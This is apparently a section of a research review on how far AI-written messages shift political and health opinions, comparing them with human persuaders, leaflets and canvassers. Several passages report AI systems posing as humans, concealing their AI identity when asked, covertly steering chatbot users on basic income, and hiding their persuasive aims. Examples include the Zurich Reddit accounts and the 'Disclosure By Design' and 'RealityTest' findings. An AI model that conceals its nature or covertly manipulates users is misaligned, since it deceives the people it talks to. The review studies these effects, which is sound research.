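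The researchers told GPT-4 to imitate a party's language without revealing which party it was, so no message could claim membership with a line such as "I've voted Republican all my life". Readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time. The researchers suspect that the imitations were inaccurate and stereotyped, as Hackenburg and Margetts suspected of tailored messages. They also told GPT-4 to pass as human in both voices, so the experiment can't be used to measure how much pretending to be human adds to persuasion.

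Writing in its ordinary voice rather than posing as a peer, GPT-4 beat the professional consultants by 3.0 points when arguing for the statements and by 2.4 when arguing against them. Its clear advantages were on right-leaning positions. All eight consultants were Democrats and may have been worse at arguing for views they rejected.

### Can readers tell?

After reading, participants in the same experiment chose the most likely author from eight options. About 22% of those who had read GPT-4's messages chose an AI language model, as did 25% of those who had read the consultants' messages. If equal numbers of people had read each kind, about 47% of the "AI" guesses would have been correct, slightly below chance. In the earlier experiment by Bai and colleagues, only about 5% of readers had suspected an AI, so suspicion had grown, but readers still couldn't tell which messages AI had written.

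Without a label, many readers don't know whether a person or an AI wrote a message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed some participants an AI-written policy message with no named author. Of these participants, 39% thought a human had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

According to the researchers, no user in Zurich's experiment ever voiced a suspicion that an AI had written the comments. However, when the moderators announced the experiment, they had to reassure users that one of the forum's rules did not stop them from discussing the fake accounts, so some people may have had doubts and kept quiet. Reddit itself did better than its users, removing 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*. The moderators' post listed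 only 13 as still active.

Passing as human may be harder for a model in a conversation about policy. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that supplied facts and evidence for a policy. Even among those who saw no AI label, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, probably because the replies were so polished and packed with information. That style was the most persuasive in the *Levers* study, so a campaign that wants its chatbot to pass as a parent may have to use fewer facts and lose some persuasiveness.

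### Does an AI label weaken the message?

If the pretence helps, a message should persuade readers less when they learn that an AI wrote it. Researchers have measured both trust in the author and change of opinion, and the results differ between the two.

*LLM or Human?* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations were trusted less after admitting they had used AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) adds that this happened even among participants who already suspected AI use. In another study, readers who learned that a writer had used AI trusted the quality of the text just as much, but thought the writer less qualified and less hard-working. Some of the experiments listed by Noels and colleagues found that people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labelled as written by AI rather than by a human, though these were ratings and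 not changes of opinion.

Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o on one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying student athletes, and measured their opinions before and after reading. One group was told that an expert AI model had written the message, another that a human policy expert had, and a third saw no label. On average, the messages moved support by 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

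That effect was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label (95% interval from a loss of 2.89 to a gain of 0.80). It was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label, with an interval of about 1.8 points either way. The labels did not detectably change how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it. Older participants, however, responded less to the AI label than to the human one.

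Attributing a message of this kind to an invented expert instead of an AI would therefore gain a campaign about one point, and probably no more than three. The gain could be different for a peer-style message, because GPT-4o argued from evidence in the study and the alternative author was an expert, not a neighbour. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty from AI labels when messages sound more personal, and readers who saw an AI label on the bin message would know that its story was invented.

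Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested AI labels in conversations with chatbots, using 60 issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. Support for the chatbot's position rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. Almost everyone remembered the label, but participants had already worked out that they were talking to an AI. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when people discover that a supposed human is a machine.

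A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Disclosing this cut the shift to 6.3 points. Participants argued back more in their own minds and found the conversation more manipulative. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, whereas the AI label alone did not have these effects on views of the campaign.

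Other experiments suggest that what people believe about a chatbot's motives matters more than knowing that it is an AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people rated a model as less persuasive when they were led to see it as politically biased, by 0.31 SD with the stronger of two treatments. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of 2,610 people, a basic AI label had no detectable effect. Stronger labels, which warned that the system tended to flatter its users, lowered trust in it but did little to reduce the influence of its advice.

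Studies of chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories offer some evidence on whether mistaking a machine for a person affects persuasion. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that these conversations work even when people think they are talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots succeed despite being perceived as AI, which implies that posing as a human would help only modestly. Both studies concern debunking, which relies largely on facts, so they are a poor guide to how well invented testimony persuades.

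### What happens when someone asks

A suspicious reader can ask an account whether it is human. Whether the model behind it admits to being an AI depends heavily on its instructions. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) put 20 versions of the question to six models. As ordinary assistants, most models admitted it almost every time. Given a simple persona with a name and an age, most admitted it less than half the time. When told to conceal it, every model admitted it less than 1.5% of the time. Adding an instruction to always tell the truth about being an AI raised that rate, but it stayed below 25%.

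*RealityTest* (2026), a larger test from the UK AI Security Institute, used questions written by real people in five languages. Across 17 text models playing roles such as customer service agent or online companion, the rate of admitting to being an AI ranged from 8% to 92%. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the model did. When told not to admit it, even the best-performing models did so less than 30% of the time.

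Professional roles have a similar effect. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), models asked about their expertise mentioned being an AI in more than 99% of answers when they had no role, but in only 36.2% when they played a professional. The same model could disclose this far more often as a financial adviser than as a neurosurgeon.

When *RealityTest* participants imagined being unsure who they were talking to, only 31% of their replies asked directly whether it was an AI. Another 18% asked about the other party's life, such as whether they were married, which a persona with an invented history can easily answer. Participants were especially reluctant to ask directly in dating conversations, perhaps because the question would offend a real person.

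When someone on a forum asks whether an account is real, the model behind it may never see the question. The 1,532 comments that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed were spread over 1,515 discussions, so the accounts hardly ever commented twice in the same one. Anyone who had asked the account posing as a surrogate mother whether she was real would probably have got no answer.

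## How far do AI-written messages shift votes and political views?

In experiments, reading a single AI-written message has moved political opinions by an average of about 2 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. Conversations with chatbots have often moved them further. But nearly all of these experiments paid participants and set the topic. When Velez and colleagues let people choose what to discuss with a chatbot over eight weeks, the chatbot's hidden arguments hardly changed their views.

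### Messages that people read once

The three experiments by Bai and colleagues are closer than most to reading a forum post, because participants read about 200 words and couldn't reply. The AI-written message argued for a ban on smoking in public places in the first experiment and a ban on assault weapons in the second. The third covered a carbon tax, a larger child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration. In the first two, some participants instead read a message by an ordinary American, or an AI-written message that another person had picked as the best of five. The table shows how many points each kind of message added to support for the policy, on a scale from 0 to 100.

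| Policy | AI message | Human message | AI message picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | 3.62 | 3.36 | 5.04 |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.81 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Four other policies | 3.15 | Not tested | Not tested |

The differences between AI and human messages could easily be due to chance. In the first two experiments combined, picking the best of five messages added about 0.9 points, just short of statistical significance. A campaign could do this cheaply, so the figures for unselected messages may understate the effect it would have.

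Readers in both groups nearly always assumed that a person had written the message, but those given AI messages rated the writer as better informed, more logical, less angry and less inclined to tell stories. The AI messages seemed to persuade through facts, logic and a calm tone, and the human messages by making their writer seem unique and original. As in the conversion studies, these impressions may be a result of being persuaded rather than its cause.

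The human messages were also more personal. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 0.66% of their text, or about one word per message, compared with 0.01% of the AI text, or about one word in every 40 messages. Many of the human writers drew on their own lives, while the models wrote something like a leaflet, but both shifted opinion by about the same amount. The experiments show that AI-written text can shift opinion when readers take it for human, but they didn't test AI messages written as if by a peer.

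The effect also varied widely between readers. Across the first two experiments, the AI messages moved strong Democrats about 5 points more than strong Republicans. That gap is bigger than the average effect, so the messages may not have persuaded strong Republicans at all. They also worked better on people who already leaned towards the policy. These were exploratory analyses of two policies, but they suggest that a short text may be least effective on the readers it is meant to convert.

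*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) concludes that making models larger does little to make static political messages more persuasive. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from staying coherent and on topic, so extra size adds little once a model can do that. The study predates current models, which differ from older ones in much more than size and might still write better posts.

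### Why studies of AI against human writers disagree

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, found in a search of work up to May 2025, that compared AI persuaders directly with human ones. The studies had 17,422 participants and provided 12 estimates. On average, AI was 0.02 standard deviations (SD) more persuasive than humans, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If opinions have an SD of 25 points, AI's average lead is half a point, and the interval runs from about one point behind humans to two points ahead. A difference near zero means that AI was about as persuasive as the humans, so it doesn't show that AI failed to persuade.

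The 12 individual estimates varied a lot, and Hölbling and colleagues calculate that about 76% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. This is unsurprising, because the studies measured different things. In one, the persuader tried to steer people towards particular answers in a quiz. In another, readers rated how effective a vaccination message seemed. Others measured agreement with propaganda or support for a policy. Seven of the estimates came from static messages and five from conversations.

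The researchers tested whether the model, the format or the subject explained the variation. None did on its own, but together they accounted for 82% of it. In this combined analysis, static messages were about half a standard deviation less persuasive, relative to humans, than conversations. That would be a very large difference, but the analysis fits six numbers to only 12 estimates, and the researchers warn that it may describe noise.

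The three factors also overlap. Every GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 experiment used static messages, and every Claude experiment used conversations. The GPT-4 experiments used both, but the static messages were all about health and the conversations were all about politics. With so few studies, the effect of having a conversation is almost impossible to separate from the effect of using a newer model or discussing a different subject. As a result, GPT-3 appears more persuasive than GPT-4 once the other factors are accounted for. Assigning formats at random within one experiment gives a better comparison. The *Levers* study did this and found a clear advantage for conversation, while *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that conversations were not clearly more persuasive than one generic message.

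### Conversations about candidates

People may hold firmer views about a presidential candidate than about a carbon tax. Lin and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change candidate preferences before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the two main candidates from 0 to 100, exchanged a few rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of them, and then rated their preference again. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the study, notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

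| Country | Participants | Shift among people who had preferred the other candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 3.9 points towards Harris, about 2 towards Trump |
| Canada | 1,530 | About 10 points in many cases |
| Poland | 2,118 | About 10 points in many cases |

In Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, puts the shift towards Trump at 2.3 points when the conversation was about political issues. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* gives 1.51. Both figures are smaller than the shift towards Harris.

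Nobody knows for certain why the effects in Canada and Poland were about three times as large. Americans may have already heard so much about Trump and Harris that a chatbot had little to add. A fourth experiment, on a proposal in Massachusetts to legalise psychedelic drugs, fits that explanation. The issue was much less familiar, and the effects also reached double digits, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

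About a third of the chatbot's effect remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai contrast the results with political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. This comparison somewhat favours the chatbot, because a conversation takes far more of a voter's time than an advert.

Much of the effect again came from facts. When the researchers stopped the chatbot from using facts and data, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, where about 2 of the 10 points would remain. The chatbots rarely used testimonials, anger or social pressure, and emotional appeals were among the less persuasive of the 27 strategies the researchers identified. These results are weak evidence about posts that seem to come from a peer, because participants knew they were talking to a machine.

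Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries the claims made for right-leaning candidates were less accurate, even though every chatbot was told to stick to facts. Czarnek suggests that the models reproduce an imbalance in what people share online, since earlier American research found that right-leaning voters were more likely to share misleading content. A campaign could therefore spread falsehoods unintentionally, and the number would depend partly on whether the campaign was left- or right-leaning.

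### Against champion debaters and canvassers

The early experiments mostly compared AI with ordinary people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared it with experts, in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants gave their opinion on one of ten British policy questions, talked to a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes without being told which, and gave their opinion again. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

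The researchers found the best ordinary human persuaders through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the policy questions themselves and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The canvassers had each held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best persuaders in each of these groups could win up to £1,000. The table gives effects in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

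| Human persuaders | Number | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI was more persuasive than humans in every comparison. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% came to support it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. No individual debater, canvasser or tournament winner was clearly more persuasive than the AI average.

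The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could reread their old conversations, see how far each had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and they were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

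The AI finally lost its lead over the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6) when Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. Under the restriction, the AI's factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Length and speed changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

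The returns to extra words diminish quickly. By a rough calculation, the restricted AI wrote about 350 words per conversation (55 words a message over 6.4 turns), and the unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900. The restricted AI achieved around 70% of the unrestricted AI's effect with less than a fifth of the words.

For peer-style posts, the tie is more relevant than the results where AI won. A model can't overwhelm anyone with 37 claims in one comment, and a human writer can spend as long as they like on a comment of the same length. The results therefore give no reason to expect a single AI-written post to persuade better than one by a skilled person, which fits what Bai and colleagues found for static messages. Any advantage would have to come from writing more posts or from continuing the argument with everyone who replies.

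The experiment gives a rough estimate of the trade-off between seeming human and persuading for an account that does reply. Participants rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale than the unrestricted one, but its persuasive effect was about 4 points smaller.

The experiment also offers a little evidence about stories. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and the comparison groups stories with two quite different techniques.

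In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. Among those who responded, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. A campaign that talked to people in January would have little effect left by an autumn election unless it kept contacting them.

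### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Somebody paid for these conversations to take place. Velez and colleagues studied what would happen if a company secretly instructed its chatbot to change users' minds during ordinary use. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks, once people were used to the service, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into three groups.

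In the hidden-persuasion group, the chatbot was told to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. If someone asked about losing their job to AI, for example, it might mention a basic income in passing. The other two groups used an ordinary version. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each person's view. Participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week, on subjects they chose.

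The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The hidden arguments shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 points for the open conversation. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect of the hidden arguments grew over time.

In a separate paid survey, the same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, moved opinion on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 SD in a single conversation, so weak arguments were not to blame. Hiding the aim was not the main problem either. Before the eight weeks began, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secretly been told to be positive about it. This moved their opinions by 0.17 SD, and some of the effect remained three weeks later.

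The main obstacle was getting the argument to people. The researchers had picked basic income because it is relevant to work, money and AI, and they expected nearly everyone to come across it. After five weeks, only a third of the group had. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. Even so, 40% of people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw a mention of basic income, and the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

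Missing 40% of the group can't explain the whole difference, though. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised the share of people who received at least one argument against their view by 51 percentage points. If the instruction had no effect on anyone it didn't reach, the effect on those it did reach is:

*effect on people reached = average effect ÷ extra share reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD*

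That is twice the average, but still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Many people saw no argument at all, and the rest of the shortfall probably comes from how little the others saw. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open one, and they appeared in the middle of a discussion about something else.

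Greater exposure might not have helped much either. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received an average of 1.87 arguments, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Both numbers are too small to show what 20 or 50 arguments would do. The effect did look larger, at about 0.14 SD for those reached, among people who'd had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison and caution against reading it as cause and effect, but it suggests that any effect of the mentions wore off quickly.

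Compared with the control group, people were also more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were small (0.11 to 0.13 SD), but the chatbot had been very restrained. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise politics more often, which users would spot more easily.

In some ways the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. Few Americans have firm opinions on basic income, and the payments kept people talking. People also talk to chatbots about elections much less often than about money. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes Claude, showing that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026. But other features of the experiment made persuasion harder. The model was only instructed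 to persuade, whereas a company could train one to do so, and participants knew the study might show them persuasive content.

The results apply more directly to chatbots than to fake peers. A chatbot has to wait for a suitable moment, whereas a campaign can post a comment under any news story. But the same two limits apply to the comment, since most people will never see it and those who do will see a few dozen words while busy with something else. The comment is closer in length to the passing mention of basic income than to the open conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues more generally that persuading people is now easier than getting their attention.

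### From opinions to signatures and votes

AI-written messages may affect three separate outcomes: what people think of a policy or candidate, how they say they will vote, and what they actually do. People can change what they do without changing their opinion. For example, someone whose support for a candidate stays at 80 out of 100 may still decide, after a conversation, to go and vote.

The petition experiments from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, measured both opinion and action. Hackenburg and colleagues had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults, for about seven minutes each, about one of several real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. The models tried to persuade people to sign without revealing that aim. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate page, entered their name and email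 address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and submitted the form.

The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation. When the researchers told models to provide facts about the issue, support for the petition rose by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 under other instructions, but signing rose by about the same amount either way (12 and 13 percentage points).

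The second experiment compared eight strategies for getting people to act. Presenting facts about the issue had the smallest effect, raising signing by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would sign raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. Arousing empathy and moral outrage raised it by more than facts did, but by less than either of those strategies. A model free to combine all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points. The best and worst results differed by only 7.5 points, so any of these conversations would have served a campaign fairly well. Emotion was at least no worse than facts at getting signatures, a better result than in most experiments on opinion.

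This may be because different people were responding. Opinions changed mostly among those who hadn't supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who already did. In the bins example, a good argument might move an opponent of the new rounds from 20 to 35, but she still wouldn't sign a petition in favour. Her neighbour already likes the idea but has never got round to signing anything, so he only needs a nudge. A campaign that wants signatures would therefore do better to write to people like him than to try to convert people like her.

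The fourth experiment against experts found a similar gain in donations. After talking to either AI or a professional canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and canvassers raised them by 7 pence. The AI was instructed to explain what a donation achieves, so facts can evidently prompt action when they concern the action itself. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new bonus, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

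Participants could sign a petition or give away part of a bonus straight after the conversation, and doing so took a minute and little or no money. Voting takes more effort and usually happens long afterwards. Votes are also secret, so researchers have to rely on what people say about their vote, as Lin and colleagues did. The petition experiments used only conversations, so they don't show whether a single post by a supposed neighbour would get anyone to sign.

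## How far do AI-written messages shift health attitudes?

Short conversations with an AI have raised people's stated intention to vaccinate by roughly 8 to 12 points on a 100-point scale in the larger trials, much as political conversations have shifted opinions. But official leaflets have raised it about as much, and it is unclear how much of the gain leads to vaccinations. In all these trials, the AI encouraged people to follow medical advice, whereas a disinformation campaign would usually discourage them from following it.

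### GPT-3 and the first Covid-19 messages

In *Working with AI to persuade*, Karinshak, Liu and colleagues (2023) were among the first to compare AI-written health messages with official ones. They used GPT-3, whose training data ended in 2019, before Covid-19 appeared. Only 22 of the 92 messages it produced were accurate, relevant and persuasive enough to use without editing. One described a nonexistent nasal spray called the CAIV-19 vaccine. Another was a short testimonial from someone who had got a flu shot and hadn't missed work with flu.

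The researchers compared ten of the usable GPT-3 messages with ten from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Each of 852 people recruited online read one message, with no author named. Readers rated GPT-3's messages as more effective and their arguments as stronger, and had more positive attitudes to the vaccine after reading them. Attitudes differed most among unvaccinated readers, who averaged 0.50 after a GPT-3 message and −0.39 after a CDC one on a nine-point scale centred on zero, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation.

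The comparison favoured GPT-3 because the researchers hand-picked its best messages but did not screen the CDC's for quality. The experiment also had no control group that read no messages, so it can't show whether either kind of message improved anyone's opinion of the vaccine.

In a second experiment, 1,496 people read the same messages, slightly edited, with one of three author labels or none. The label did not always match the real author. The table shows how readers rated the strength of the argument, out of 5.

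| Label shown | Written by the CDC | Written by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.60 | 3.93 |
| CDC | 3.82 | 3.81 |
| Doctors | 3.70 | 3.79 |
| AI | 3.63 | 3.60 |

GPT-3's messages scored clearly higher only when neither set carried a label. With any label, the two sets scored within 0.1 points of each other. Labelling GPT-3's messages as AI-written lowered their score by 0.33 points, and readers trusted AI less (3.10 out of 5) than the CDC (3.77) or doctors (3.98). But attitudes to vaccination were similar whatever the label, and Gallegos and colleagues later found much the same for political messages. The experiment didn't include a label such as "a mother of two", which would have been closer to a peer-style message.

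GPT-3 is now long out of date, and later trials have mostly tested conversations instead of single messages.

### Chatbots against official leaflets

Several of these trials concern human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes almost all cervical cancers. Parents have to decide about the vaccine while their children are young, and many put it off. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose children were unvaccinated or might be. On average, the parents put their chance of getting the child vaccinated within a year at 27 out of 100. Their main reasons for holding back were side effects, a feeling that vaccination was a family decision, and the child not being sexually active.

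A quarter of the parents received no message. Another quarter spent at least three minutes reading about 600 words of their own country's official material. The rest talked for at least three minutes to GPT-4o, which replied either in its usual style or in a more conversational one limited to three sentences per message. The table shows how many points each approach added to parents' stated chance of vaccinating, compared with no message.

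| | Straight after | 15 days later | 45 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official material | 13.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 12.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Chatbot, chatty style | 8.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

In Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026), Sharath Chandra Guntuku, senior author of a study that compared chatbots with official material, says, "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test." The standard chatbot was initially about as persuasive as the official material, and the chatty version was significantly less persuasive than the official material.

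The researchers had told the chatbot each parent's main reason for not vaccinating, a kind of tailoring that the political experiments by Hackenburg and Margetts and by Behl and Zarbock left out. The chatbot still did no better than a leaflet written for everybody. Every chatbot in the trial had this information, so the trial can't show whether the tailoring helped.

After 45 days, the official material was clearly ahead of no message, while the usual chatbot's lead over no message narrowly missed statistical significance (95% interval −0.05 to 7.46). The official material was only 2.2 points ahead of the chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper and the university's account both conclude that only the official material had a lasting effect, which is a stronger claim than these results support. About 44% of the official material's initial effect remained, compared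 with 31% and 35% for the two chatbots. Political persuasion has faded by a similar amount after a month.

A larger American trial gave a similar result. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* reports an October 2025 experiment with 7,368 people who either had unvaccinated children or had no children yet. Talking to GPT-4 Turbo raised their intention to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points and daughters by 7.7, compared with an unrelated conversation. A CDC brochure raised it by 8.0 and 5.5. The chatbot's lead of about 2 points could be due to chance. In a comparison the researchers had not planned, the chatbot was significantly more likely than the brochure to produce jumps of more than 30 points. A conversation may help most when someone has one particular worry that a brochure doesn't settle.

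The chatbot was also much more accurate than GPT-3 had been. A second model with web search checked all 15,559 of its claims and rated 0.4% medically inaccurate. The political chatbots in the *Levers* study were far less accurate, perhaps because medical evidence on HPV is easier to find and less disputed than evidence about policy.

In the *Levers* study, conversations were clearly more persuasive than static messages, but those messages were only 200 words long. The official HPV material was about three times that length, and participants had to keep it on screen for three minutes. A leaflet may work as well as a chatbot when people read it properly. Few parents would spend three minutes on a government web page without being paid, and participants chose to spend over a minute longer with the usual chatbot than with the official material. However, 72 people in the two chatbot groups opened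 the survey but left before giving their final answer, compared with nine in the group that read the official material.

### Covid-19 and measles

Chatbots were able to improve attitudes to vaccines before language models were in common use. Brand and Stafford, in *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines*, repeated a French experiment with vaccine-hesitant people in Britain. Participants chose questions from a branching dialogue, and their attitudes to the Covid-19 vaccines improved, as in the French experiment. Part of a chatbot's effect may therefore come from letting people choose which worry to read about, which doesn't require AI-written text.

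*Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism* compared ChatGPT with a fact sheet in a study of 743 vaccine sceptics. Three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT reduced participants' confidence in their sceptical beliefs by 6.4% and their intention to refuse a Covid-19 vaccine by 4.3%. The fact sheet reduced each by less than 1.9%, but it reduced belief in specific false claims about as much as ChatGPT did. Neither changed scepticism about vaccines in general, and ChatGPT's effect on intention to refuse had weakened a month later.

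The largest shift came from a small trial on MMR, the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. *Informational briefing followed by LLM-guided motivational interview increases MMR vaccination intent* reports on 180 hesitant American parents. Half read four short panels about the vaccine and then talked to an AI that used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out a person's own reasons for changing. The other half read and talked about child car seats. Afterwards, intention to vaccinate was 1.03 points higher in the first group than in the second on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 17 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

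The car-seat group is a good control for the effect of reading panels and chatting to an AI. But the MMR group received both a briefing and a conversation, so the briefing's four panels might have produced most of the gain. The HPV trials suggest this is a real possibility.

### From intending to vaccinate to doing it

A parent who intends to vaccinate still has to find a clinic, book a time, perhaps pay, and take the child there. In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, no approach detectably raised the share of parents who said their child had been vaccinated within 45 days. The approaches also had no effect on donations to an immunisation charity or clicks on a link for booking an appointment.

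With so few vaccinations, though, the trial could have missed a useful effect. The odds of vaccination were 1.72 times as high with the usual chatbot as with no message, but the 95% interval runs from 0.89 to 3.31. If 7 in 100 children in the no-message group were vaccinated, the estimate would mean about 11 or 12 in 100 with the chatbot. The interval would run from 6 in 100, slightly fewer than with no message, to 20 in 100, nearly three times as many.

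In a trial in China, a chatbot led more parents to act on HPV vaccination for their daughters, but their stated willingness to vaccinate did not change. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,671 parents of girls aged about 12 to 15 in 180 school classes. Whole classes were randomly assigned so that parents who knew each other through a class would be in the same group. Half of the classes got access to the chatbot for two weeks, and the other half got only the usual local promotion of the vaccine.

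By the end, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the other group. Most of these were bookings, and only 17 girls in the chatbot group (1.3%) and one in the other (0.1%) had been vaccinated. The share of parents who said they were willing to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, to 70.9% with the chatbot and 68.1% without. In the chatbot group, about ten times as many parents said they were willing as had acted.

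The chatbot probably helped parents who were already willing to vaccinate, just as the petition conversations helped people who already supported the cause. Parents typically used it once, for about three minutes, and asked a median of 12 questions. They asked most about side effects and safety, but also about eligibility, cost and where to get the vaccine. Nearly half of the chatbot group went on to consult a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of the other parents.

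Hou and colleagues gave the comparison group no leaflet or other new information, so a good leaflet might have had the same effect. The effect of any message is also limited where most families have to pay for the vaccine. The cheapest one costs about $48 a dose, and high prices and limited supply hold back even willing parents, according to LSHTM, the London public health university that took part in the study.

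Studies of some chatbot programmes have reported much larger effects on behaviour. In *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, a trial among South Asians in Hong Kong, about 68% of those offered the chatbot were vaccinated against flu within three months of finishing, compared with 2% of the control group. Because the trial tested a whole programme, its result is weak evidence of how persuasive any piece of AI-written text is. Sehgal and colleagues make a similar point about two trials in China, on pneumonia vaccination and HIV self-testing, in which partly or fully scripted chatbots were part of a health service.

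The effect also seems to depend on how much effort the action takes. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) tested AI messages about bowel cancer screening. Its chatbot made people more willing to do a stool test, but not to have a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel.

### Stories, empathy and peers

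None of these trials compared an AI-written patient's story with an AI-written list of facts, which would be the most direct test of the messages this report covers. Reviews by Zebregs and colleagues and by Freling and colleagues, which looked at human-written messages, give some reason to expect stories to work better on health than on politics.

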